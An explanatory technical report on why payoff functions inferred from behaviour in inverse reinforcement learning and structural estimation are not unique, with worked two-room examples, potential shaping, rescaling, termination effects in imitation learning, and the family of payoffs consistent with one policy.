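# Why payoff functions inferred from behaviour are not unique, and what behaviour can reveal

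## The problem of inferring payoffs from choices

Inferring payoffs from choices means working out what an agent gains from its actions by watching which actions it takes. The agent may be a car buyer, a mouse in a maze, a taxi driver or a robot. The observer sees what the agent did in each situation, assumes it was trying to maximise some payoff, and looks for the payoff function r(s,a), which gives the agent's immediate payoff for action a in situation s. Machine-learning researchers call this function a reward function and the search for it inverse reinforcement learning. Control engineers usually assume the agent minimises a cost instead, and call the search inverse optimal control. In economics, the search is part of structural estimation, which tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind people's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement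 Learning*, compare the economic and machine-learning versions and find that the two fields arrived separately at nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted in 2024 to 110 million trips from Google Maps.

Many different payoff functions make the same behaviour optimal. Even someone who knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation could not tell which of those payoff functions the agent has, so a longer record of the same behaviour does not help.

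### A single choice

The simplest case is a choice with no later consequences. Suppose a person can have tea or coffee and takes tea. If the person took the better option, the choice shows only that the payoff of tea is at least as high as the payoff of coffee. Payoffs of 2 and 0 lead to the same choice as payoffs of 200 and 199. The choice doesn't even show that the person prefers tea, since someone who enjoys both equally might also have taken it. If the person takes tea every morning for a year when offered the same two options, the observer learns nothing more about the payoffs than on the first morning.

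### Choices with consequences

Most choices also affect what the agent can do next. The standard framework for such choices is the Markov decision process, which consists of an environment, a payoff function and a discount factor. The environment includes the possible states, the actions, and a transition rule p(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. This report treats the payoff function as separate from the environment because an observer can often see the environment but can never see the payoff.

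A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. (Economists more often use "policy" for a tax or a regulation.) The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a payoff once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a payoff of 2 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.5 today.

Two further quantities describe the agent's prospects. The value function V(s) is the total discounted payoff the agent expects from state s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the immediate payoff of a in s plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

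Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'), where the sum runs over the next states s'.

An exactly optimal agent takes an action with the highest Q in every state, so for this agent

V(s) = max Q(s,a), where the maximum runs over the actions a.

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation. V appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. One way to find it is to substitute any guess for V into the right-hand side, then repeat with the result.

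### Two rooms

An environment with two rooms, A and B, is enough to show most of the difficulties. In each room, an agent can stay or move to the other, and both actions always succeed. The agent receives a payoff of 2 each time it stays in A and 0 for any other action. The discount factor is 0.5.

If the agent stays in A for ever, then V(A) = 2 + 0.5 × V(A), so V(A) = 4. Moving from B gives a payoff of 0 now and leads to A one step later. If moving is the best action in B, then V(B) = 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The four action values confirm that staying is best in A and moving is best in B.

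| Room | Action | Payoff now | Next room | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 2 | A | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| A | move | 0 | B | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| B | stay | 0 | B | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| B | move | 0 | A | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

Repeated substitution converges to the same answer. If both rooms start at zero, the successive values for A are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the gap to 4 halves each time.

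The optimal policy is to stay in A and move from B, and an observer can learn nothing more from this agent's behaviour. Suppose a second agent receives 2 for any action in A, including leaving, whereas the first receives its payoff only for staying there. For the second agent, V(A) is still 4 and V(B) is still 2. Leaving A is worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is more than it was for the first agent but less than the 4 from staying. The second agent therefore also stays in A and moves from B, so an observer cannot tell the two agents apart, however long they watch.

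Another, less interesting candidate is a payoff that is the same for everything. An agent with this payoff has no reason to prefer any action, so every policy is optimal for it, including the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observer cannot rule out this candidate no matter how many other environments they watch the agent in.

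### Agents that vary their choices

The exactly optimal agent has a practical defect as a model of people. Where one action is strictly best, the model has the agent take it every time, whereas people in what looks like the same state do different things. A single unexpected choice would then refute the model outright. Much of the literature therefore works with a softmax agent, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ):

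π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ), where the sum runs over all the actions a' open to the agent in s.

The number λ is the noise scale. As λ shrinks towards zero the agent approaches the exactly optimal one, and as λ grows its choices approach a uniform lottery. The definition of Q stays as it was, but the value function takes a smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over the actions a.

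Economists and machine-learning researchers explain the variation differently. Economists assume that every action carries a small random bonus or penalty that only the agent sees, and that the agent takes the action that is best with these shocks included. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the formulas above hold exactly. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent receives an extra payoff for the randomness of its policy, measured by entropy. Rawat and Rust show that the two approaches lead to the same equations, though they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. In both cases V now includes the shocks or the entropy bonus, so it is somewhat higher than it would be with payoffs from r alone.

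With λ = 1, the agent with a payoff for staying in A has V(A) ≈ 4.11 and V(B) ≈ 2.41. It stays in A about 95% of the time and moves from B about 70% of the time. The agent with a payoff for being in A stays in A and moves from B about 73% of the time each. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by counting how often they stay and move, which was impossible when both were exactly optimal. Their occasional worse choices are informative because an agent makes a worse choice less often the more it loses by it.

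Some papers combine the two models. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, puts the exactly optimal agent's Q into the softmax formula. Rawat and Rust note that this treats variation in the agent's choices as error in optimising, while an agent that follows the softmax model itself allows for its own future variation when it plans. The difference is small in the two rooms (95% and 73%, against 95% and 70%), but an observer who fits one model to an agent of the other kind will infer somewhat different payoffs.

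### Identification and estimation

If the environment, the discount factor and the noise scale are known, each payoff function leads to one softmax policy. The identification problem is whether each policy comes from only one payoff function. Economists call a payoff function identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under stated assumptions, and partially identified if the data would only narrow it down to a set. Payoff functions that produce the same observed behaviour are observationally equivalent. In the two-room example, two payoff functions gave the same policy, so payoffs are not identified for exactly optimal agents.

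A softmax agent's policy does not determine its payoff function either. The payoff function in the two rooms consists of four numbers, one for each action in each room. Because the chances of staying and moving in each room add up to one, the policy contains only two free numbers, which are not enough to determine the four payoffs.

It helps to see what the two numbers are. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

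λ log( π(a|s) / π(a'|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'),

so choice frequencies reveal differences between the action values in a state, and nothing about their level. For the agent with a payoff for staying in A, the difference between staying and moving is about 2.85 in A. Of this, 2 is immediate payoff, and the other 0.85 is the discounted advantage of being in A rather than B at the next step. The observer sees only the total. An agent with a larger immediate payoff and a smaller stake in the future could show the same 2.85. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard this separation of immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the field. They prove that a softmax policy carries no direct information about the value function, so an observer can assign any value to each state and find a payoff function to match.

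Estimating the policy from a finite record of behaviour is a separate and comparatively easy problem. The obvious method, given by Cao and colleagues, is to count how often the agent took action a in state s and divide by the number of times it was in s. If every state keeps recurring, this fraction converges to π(a|s), and similar counting recovers the transition rule. A softmax agent keeps returning to every state as long as it can get from each state to every other, because it tries every action now and then. But the exactly optimal agent in the two rooms never leaves A once it is there, so an observer who arrives after that will never find out what it does in B.

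A longer record of choices lets the observer estimate π more accurately, and an infinite record would determine π exactly. But the record gives information only about π, so if two payoff functions lead to the same π, even an infinite record cannot distinguish between them.

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study a controller that steers a linear system so as to minimise a quadratic cost. They show that recovering the cost is in general ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer, and they work out exactly when this happens. They also construct an estimator of the cost and prove that the control rule it implies converges to the true rule as observations accumulate, even where the estimated cost need not converge to the true cost.

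### Origins

The problem first appeared in control theory. In the RAND memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem and looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy. They found solutions in some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. His central theorem concerns the return difference, which measures how much feedback suppresses disturbances. A stable control law is optimal for some loss of this kind if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency.

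*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) treats the two parts of Kalman's question separately: whether any cost makes the rule optimal, and which costs do. The theorem answers the first part, and the answer is sometimes no because Kalman's class of losses is narrow. If any payoff function is allowed, the first part becomes trivial, because a constant payoff makes every rule optimal, but the second becomes much harder.

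Economists came to the problem through data on people's decisions about work, schooling and retirement. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, wanted to estimate models of these decisions with less computation than it takes to solve the Bellman equation for every candidate payoff function. Their method uses an inversion theorem, which Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice*, describe as a one-to-one mapping between choice probabilities and the values the agent attaches to its options. In the softmax case the inversion is the logarithm formula above, which gives only differences in Q. Recovering payoffs from these differences requires further assumptions. The usual reference for this limit is a handbook chapter, Rust (1994), *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*.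 Citing it, Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, remarked that economists knew little about the identification of these models "except that they are generically not identified".

In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page abstract. Cao and colleagues credit it with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one function from it. Economists had reached their version of the result several years earlier.

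### Imitation and prediction

Whether this non-uniqueness matters depends on what the observer wants the payoff function for. An engineer who wants a car to imitate a skilled driver, for example, can infer a payoff function from the driver's behaviour and train the car to maximise it. The engineer could also copy the driver's policy directly, but Ng and Russell argued that a payoff function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. For imitation, any payoff function that reproduces the behaviour will do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

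The other purpose is to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data give almost no evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred buyers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions. A payoff function that merely fits the purchases people make now is not enough to support such a conclusion.

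The economist Robert Lucas gave the general argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. People's decision rules are their best responses to the conditions they face, so the rules change when a government changes those conditions. A model that only records the old rules will then mispredict. On this view, the remedy is to model people's preferences, which stay fixed while the rules change. Cao and colleagues apply this argument to inverse reinforcement learning, where predicting what agents will do in a changed environment may require finding the specific rewards they face, rather than just some rewards that fit the observed policy.

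Suppose someone offers each of the two exactly optimal agents in the two rooms an extra payoff of 2 every time it leaves A. The agent with a payoff for staying in A could alternate between the rooms and collect 2 on every second step, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 2.67 from A. Staying is worth 4, so it turns the offer down. The agent with a payoff for being in A would collect 4 on every second step, worth about 5.33, so it starts leaving. The two behaved identically before the offer, so an observer who had attributed one agent's payoff function to the other would have predicted its behaviour correctly until the offer and wrongly afterwards.

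## Offsets and rescalings that leave behaviour unchanged

Adding a constant to a payoff function is the simplest of several changes that leave behaviour unchanged. If one agent receives 10 more than another at every step, whatever it does, the two will make the same choices. They will still do so if both are offered a payment such as the 2 for leaving A, which was enough to distinguish the two agents in the two rooms.

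### Constants and offsets that depend on time

Suppose every payoff rises by a constant c. The agent then receives an extra c now, an extra γc (after discounting) one step later, and so on, which adds up to

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ).

Every plan gains this same amount, so the best plan does not change. In the two rooms, where γ = 0.5, adding 10 to all four payoffs raises all four action values by 20, from 4, 1, 1 and 2 to 24, 21, 21 and 22.

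A softmax agent's choices do not change either, because adding k to every action value in a state multiplies every term in the softmax formula by exp(k/λ), which cancels. The smoothed maximum rises by exactly k, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Kang uses this fact to show that the average of the random shocks in the economists' model does not affect the choice probabilities. A non-zero average, such as the standard Gumbel distribution's mean of about 0.58, only adds the same constant to every action value.

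Rawat and Rust point out that an algorithm can compute the right policy even if it gets the level of the value function V badly wrong, because the policy does not depend on that level. Such errors can arise when an algorithm minimises the violation of the Bellman equation. A candidate V that is too high by C in every state violates the equation by only (1−γ)C, so with γ = 0.99, an error of 100 produces a violation of only 1.

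The offset may also vary over time, as long as it depends on nothing else. For example, an employer might pay all staff a yearly bonus regardless of their work. If the offset at step t is b(t), every plan gains b(0) + γb(1) + γ²b(2) + …, which is finite if the offsets are bounded. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. At any later step, the rest of the sum is also the same for every plan the agent could choose. Behaviour therefore gives no evidence about whether an agent's life is getting better or worse for reasons unrelated to its state or actions.

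### Offsets that depend on the state

An offset that depends on the state usually changes behaviour, because the agent can seek out the states where the offset is high. Suppose the agent receives an extra 10 in room B, whichever action it takes. This gives neither action in B an immediate advantage over the other, but it makes being in B worth much more. Staying in B forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, so leaving A is worth 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10. Staying in A forever is worth only 4, so the agent leaves A and never returns.

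A small offset of this kind, such as an extra 1 in B, does not change the behaviour of an exactly optimal agent. Once the extra exceeds 2, the agent no longer moves out of B, and once it exceeds 4, the agent also leaves A. For the softmax agent, any extra in B, however small, changes the frequencies of its choices.

### Potential shaping

A state offset becomes harmless if a second offset compensates for it. Take any function Φ of the state. Whenever the agent acts in s, subtract Φ(s) from its payoff and add the discounted Φ of the state it reaches:

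r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where E is the average over the next states s'.

Machine-learning researchers call this potential shaping and call Φ the potential, a name that comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares Φ to potential energy, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route.

To see why shaping is harmless, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added terms is

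[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change the state it starts from, so all its plans lose the same amount.

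The Bellman equation gives the same result one step at a time, and it covers the softmax agent too. Try V' = V − Φ as the new value function. The new action values are then

Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

All the actions in s lose the same Φ(s), so their maximum, ordinary or smoothed, also falls by Φ(s), which agrees with V' = V − Φ. The equation has only one solution, so this must be it. Klassen (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the same shift applies to the value of every policy. A policy that falls 0.3 short of the optimum before shaping therefore falls 0.3 short afterwards.

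In the two rooms, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Room | Action | Payoff | Shaped payoff | Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A | move | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5 | 1 | −9 |
| B | move | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 2 | −8 |

Moving from A to B now has a payoff of 5 and staying has a payoff of only 2, yet the agent stays, because later losses cancel the 5. If the agent goes to B and comes straight back, it loses 10 one step later, which is equivalent to losing 5 today. If it remains in B, it loses 5 at every step from then on, which is also equivalent to losing 5 today. In B, the agent returns to A, even though that action has the lowest payoff in the table. Losing 10 once is equivalent to losing 5 at every step forever, so the agent returns for the 2 per step available in A, as it did before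 shaping. A softmax agent's choice frequencies also stay the same.

Offering the agent extra payoffs would not reveal whether it has the original or the shaped payoff function. If we add 2 to both functions for leaving A, they still differ by the same shaping term, so they still lead to the same behaviour.

If the potential Φ is instead the value function itself, with Φ(A) = 4 and Φ(B) = 2, the shaped payoffs in A are 0 for staying and −3 for moving, and those in B are −1 for staying and 0 for moving. Every state then has value zero, so an agent that cared only about its immediate payoff would behave exactly like the original one. Watching an agent move from B to A therefore cannot show whether it moves for what it will receive in A or because it dislikes staying in B.

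The harmless offsets from earlier are special cases. A constant offset c corresponds to a potential of −c/(1−γ) in every state. An offset that depends only on time corresponds to a potential that changes over time, an extension that Jenner and colleagues credit to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

### The theorem of 1999

Researchers became interested in these transformations because they wanted to train agents faster. An agent that receives a payoff only when it reaches a distant goal may take a long time to find it, so designers add smaller payoffs for progress, but these can produce unintended behaviour. Klassen cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each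 circle that led towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. They let the payoff R(s,a,s') depend on the next state as well, so that one shaping term can serve in every environment. (With payoffs of the form r(s,a), the term contains an average over next states and so depends on the transition rule.) Let the states, the actions and the discount factor γ < 1 be given, and let F(s,a,s') be the addition. Their theorem, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full, has two halves:

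- If some function Φ satisfies F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for all s, a and s', then for every transition rule and every payoff function R, the policies that are optimal with R + F are also optimal with R, and vice versa.
- If no such Φ exists, then there are a transition rule and a payoff function R for which no policy that is optimal with R + F is optimal with R.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus (1975) with a result similar to the first half.

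The proof of the second half constructs a case in which adding F makes the agent take a worse route. If F is not a shaping term, some state has two routes out of it, one direct and one with a detour, on which the discounted totals of F differ by Δ. R can be chosen so that the route with the smaller total is better by Δ/2. Adding F then makes the other route better by Δ/2, so the agent switches. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends this construction to agents that are still learning what environment they are in.

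Shaping is thus the only safe addition for a designer who does not know the environment or the payoff. Other additions may be harmless in particular cases. The extra 1 in room B did not affect the exactly optimal agent when staying in A gave a payoff of 2, but it would make the agent leave if staying gave only 0.25.

For an observer, potential shaping is therefore the minimum ambiguity, present in every environment. It accounts for all of the ambiguity when the agent is softmax with a known noise scale, but an exactly optimal agent usually leaves more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. Designers can use this additional freedom. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method for turning exploration bonuses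 into additions that preserve the optimal policies even though their total depends on what the agent does, which is impossible with a potential. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns additions that must preserve the optimal policies in every task.

The original proof of the second half also assumes that any state might follow any other. A designer often knows that some transitions are impossible. A robot on a grid, for instance, cannot jump to the far corner, even if nobody knows where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that only shaping terms are safe to add even when such jumps are ruled out. Their proof assumes a much weaker condition, which is roughly that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. The two rooms meet this condition, so even someone who knows exactly how the rooms work, but not what the agent's payoff is,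 can safely add only shaping terms.

Jenner and colleagues also showed how to recognise a shaping term without finding its potential. Its discounted total must be the same along any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. In the rooms, an agent can get from A to A in two steps by staying twice or by going to B and back. With Φ(B) = 10, the shaping terms add up to 0 on the first route and to 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on the second. The flat extra of 10 in B adds 0 on the first route and 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the second, so it cannot be a shaping term.

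### Rescaling and the noise scale

Multiplying every payoff by a positive number k multiplies the value of every plan by k, so the ranking of plans stays the same. For example, multiplying every payoff by 100 raises the payoff for staying in A from 2 to 200 but doesn't change what an exactly optimal agent does, so we can't infer the scale of the payoffs from its behaviour.

A softmax agent's choices, by contrast, depend on how large Q is compared with λ. With λ = 1, doubling the payoff for staying in A from 2 to 4 raises the frequency of staying there from about 95% to 99.7%, and the frequency of moving out of B from about 70% to 87%. If λ doubles as well, the frequencies return to 95% and 70%. An observer can therefore infer the ratio r/λ, up to shaping, but cannot distinguish an agent with large payoffs and noisy choices from one with small payoffs and careful choices.

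The usual remedy is to set λ to 1 by convention, as Kang does, which measures payoffs in units of noise. This makes comparisons between groups of people risky. If one group's inferred payoffs are twice as large as another's, the first group may care twice as much, or it may choose more consistently. Ratios within one agent's payoff function are safer. Suppose a driver's inferred payoff is −0.1 for each minute of travel and −0.5 for each dollar of toll. The driver would then pay 20 cents to save a minute, or 12 dollars to save an hour, and would pay the same amount if the true payoffs were −0.2 and −1 with λ = 2.

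*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists correct normalisation of the scale as one condition for a route-choice model to support such interpretations. It also describes models in which the noise scale varies across road links. No single unit then applies to the whole network, and an observer who assumes one will mistake some differences in noise for differences in payoff.

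### When actions decide how long an episode lasts

All the results on offsets so far assume that the task never ends. But many tasks do end, often at a time that depends on the agent's actions. A constant c received for n steps is worth c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which depends on n, so a positive constant gives the agent a reason to continue and a negative one gives it a reason to stop.

Suppose that room A also has an exit, which gives a payoff of 5 and ends the episode. Staying forever is worth 4, so the agent takes the exit. Now add 10 to every payoff. Staying is worth 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24 and the exit is worth 15, so the agent stays. Behaviour changes because, by convention, the agent receives nothing after the episode ends. If it went on receiving the constant, the exit would be worth 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 25, and the agent would still leave. An observer who has good reason to believe the convention, and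 who sees the agent leave, can therefore infer that any constant added to the original payoffs is at most 1 per step.

Potential shaping fails for the same reason. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when an episode ends after N steps in state s_N, the shaping terms sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's actions influence s_N. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the endings are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent picks the wrong one whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this condition was added later and is not part of the 1999 theorem.

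The problem caused trouble in imitation learning. In generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's. Its output D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1 and is high for actions that look like the expert's. The learner's payoff is a function of D, commonly either −log(1−D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these methods implicitly assigned a payoff of zero to everything after an episode ended. The first formula therefore encouraged the learner to prolong the episode and the second encouraged it to end the episode early, whatever the expert had done.

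They illustrated this with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. With γ = 0.99 and the formula −log(1−D), this detour is worse than the expert's route only if the reward for the expert's first step is less than about 2% of the reward for its last step. With a fully trained discriminator, it is about 63%, so the learner prefers to loop. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, later analysed a learner that copies the expert up to the last step and then delays finishing forever. In their model, this gives a higher return than finishing the task whenever γ is above about 0.62, and in practice γ is usually close to 1.

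Kostrikov and colleagues tested a constant payoff on Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot in which an episode ends when the robot gets into a bad pose. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner received the same positive payoff at every step and no information from any demonstration. A constant payoff makes every policy optimal when episodes never end, but in Hopper it favours policies that make episodes last longer. The learner scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a learner that directly copied the expert's actions. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has inferred anything about the expert's payoff.

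A second experiment showed the opposite effect. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People controlling the arm in virtual reality supplied 600 demonstrations. With the formula −log(1−D), the learner failed completely because finishing the task would have cut off its payoffs. Kostrikov and colleagues then added a state for "the episode is over" and let the discriminator learn a payoff for that state too. With this change, the learner quickly picked up the tasks from the same demonstrations.

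Later researchers developed a standard test for this bias, a built-in preference for ending an episode or for prolonging it, and looked for other remedies. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair in which the learner can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third and end the episode early. All payoffs are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with either preference will do well on one and badly on the other.

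Jena and colleagues found a weakness in the learned payoff for the end state. They trained learners in five small grid worlds on 1,000 expert episodes each. In three of these worlds an episode could also end in the wrong way, for example when the learner touched lava or opened the wrong door. Both the method of Kostrikov and colleagues and the formula log D produced inferior policies in these three worlds. If much of the total payoff comes from being in the end state, ending wrongly is worth almost as much as ending correctly. Jena and colleagues obtained better results in these worlds with the formula log D − log(1−D), which can be positive or negative and needs no extra state.

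Kostrikov and colleagues had warned against relying on that formula alone. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy actions, so most payoffs are negative and the learner does best by ending the episode quickly. Jena and colleagues' theoretical argument for the formula assumes a discriminator that already recognises every expert action, so it does not apply to this early phase. Their experiments are better evidence about it, but cover only short tasks that took the expert about ten steps.

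## All the payoffs consistent with one observed policy

The payoff functions consistent with a softmax agent's policy differ only by potential shaping, and one formula describes them all. Many more payoff functions are consistent with the policy of an exactly optimal agent, because its behaviour only tells us which inequalities the payoffs must satisfy.

### One payoff function for each value function

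Suppose an observer knows a softmax agent's policy π, the environment, the discount factor and the noise scale. Because the agent's value function V is the smoothed maximum of its action values, the softmax formula is the same as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side but neither r nor V. Anyone who knew V could calculate r by moving the other terms across. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one payoff function that leads to the policy π and has v as its value function:

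r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Their only condition on the policy is that it gives every action a positive probability, which is always true of a softmax agent.

The rearrangement already shows that at most one payoff function goes with each v. To see that this one works, substitute v into the Bellman equation. The action values are Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and their smoothed maximum is

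λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the equation, and the softmax formula turns these action values back into π.

The last step is to rule out a second solution V. Let g = V − v. Subtracting the two versions of the Bellman equation gives

exp(g(s)/λ) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]/λ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g/λ). In the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g, which is possible only if max g ≤ 0. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g ≥ 0, so g is zero everywhere.

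The two-room example shows how different the resulting payoff functions can look. The table starts from the softmax agent that receives 2 for staying in A, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and gives the payoffs for three choices of v.

| Room | Action | Frequency | v(A) = 4.11, v(B) = 2.41 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 95% | 2 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| A | move | 5% | 0 | −2.91 | −7.91 |
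| B | stay | 30% | 0 | −1.21 | 3.79 |
| B | move | 70% | 0 | −0.36 | 9.64 |

The fourth column contains the original payoffs. In the last column, being in B is worth 10 to the agent and being in A is worth nothing. The agent still spends most of its time in A, because it loses almost 8 when it leaves A and gains almost 10 when it leaves B. The observer therefore cannot tell which room the agent would choose to start in.

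Cao and colleagues show that the earlier count of free numbers in the two rooms works for any environment. With n states and k actions, the payoff function has nk numbers and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent ones. That leaves n numbers undetermined, the values v(s), one for each state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the policy supplies 9,000 of the 10,000 numbers. One of the 1,000 free numbers is the harmless constant, and the other 999 concern how the payoffs divide between the present and the future. If the task lasts a fixed number of steps and the payoffs may change from step to step, there are n free numbers for every step.

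Any two payoff functions in this family differ by potential shaping, with the difference between their value functions as the potential. Economists knew this long ago. Hotz and Miller's 1993 inversion already recovered the differences between action values from choice probabilities. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities can differ only by potential shaping, and Cao and colleagues with the explicit version for agents that value entropy.

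### The log-policy solution

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest member of the family, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which is the fifth column of the table. An action that the agent almost always takes has a payoff near zero, and a rare action has a large negative payoff. Every state is worth the same to an agent with this payoff function, so it would behave the same way with any discount factor.

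This solution exists for every policy that gives all actions a positive probability, including policies that serve no purpose. Suppose a person in the two rooms rolls a die at each step and changes rooms on a six. With λ = 1, payoffs of log(5/6) ≈ −0.18 for staying and log(1/6) ≈ −1.79 for moving fit this behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the person wants anything. The softmax model can fail to fit data from a single policy only if the observer restricts the payoff function, for example by requiring it to depend only on the room.

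The same fact limits what inverse reinforcement learning can add to plain imitation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares a standard inverse method with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. The paper proves that if the inverse method searches among the log-policies of some class of policies, it finds the same policy as cloning does within that class. The payoff function then adds no information to the cloned policy. The inverse method has an advantage when a few payoff terms explain the behaviour but the policy is hard to describe.

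A method can also recover the log-policy without being designed to. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu and colleagues, trains a discriminator whose formula has separate terms for a payoff and a potential. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely and the environment is deterministic, the two terms sum to the log-policy. The discriminator has then learned the expert's choice probabilities, but separating the payoff from the potential requires further assumptions.

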